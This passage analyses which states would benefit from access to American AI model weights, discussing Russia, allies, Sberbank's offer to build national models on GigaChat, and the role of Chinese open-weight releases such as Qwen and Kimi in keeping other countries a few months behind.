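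Among these states, Russia would probably gain the most. It can't openly buy answers from American models, as France or India can, and a country short of chips saves a lot of computing by running a finished model instead of training one. Allies would mainly gain more secure access, because Washington couldn't cut them off from weights on their own servers the way it cut them off from Fable 5 in June.

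Weights alone would help poorer states less. Sberbank has offered to build national models for friendly governments. Its deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, says partners can already download GigaChat but lack the specialists to adapt it. He admits in Dnes.bg's *Руският изкуствен интелект изостава, но имал отлични "традиционни ценности"* that such models would at first be less capable in some areas than those of Anthropic or DeepSeek. Those governments could also hire someone to adapt Kimi or Qwen.

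Other states can stay a few months behind American models mainly because Chinese companies publish their weights. Alibaba has already kept Qwen4-Max private, and Beijing's draft export rules could restrict other large models. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, states that now download their models would have to rely on older releases and their own labs. Withholding American weights would then delay Russia by a year or more, even if it still delayed China by only seven months.
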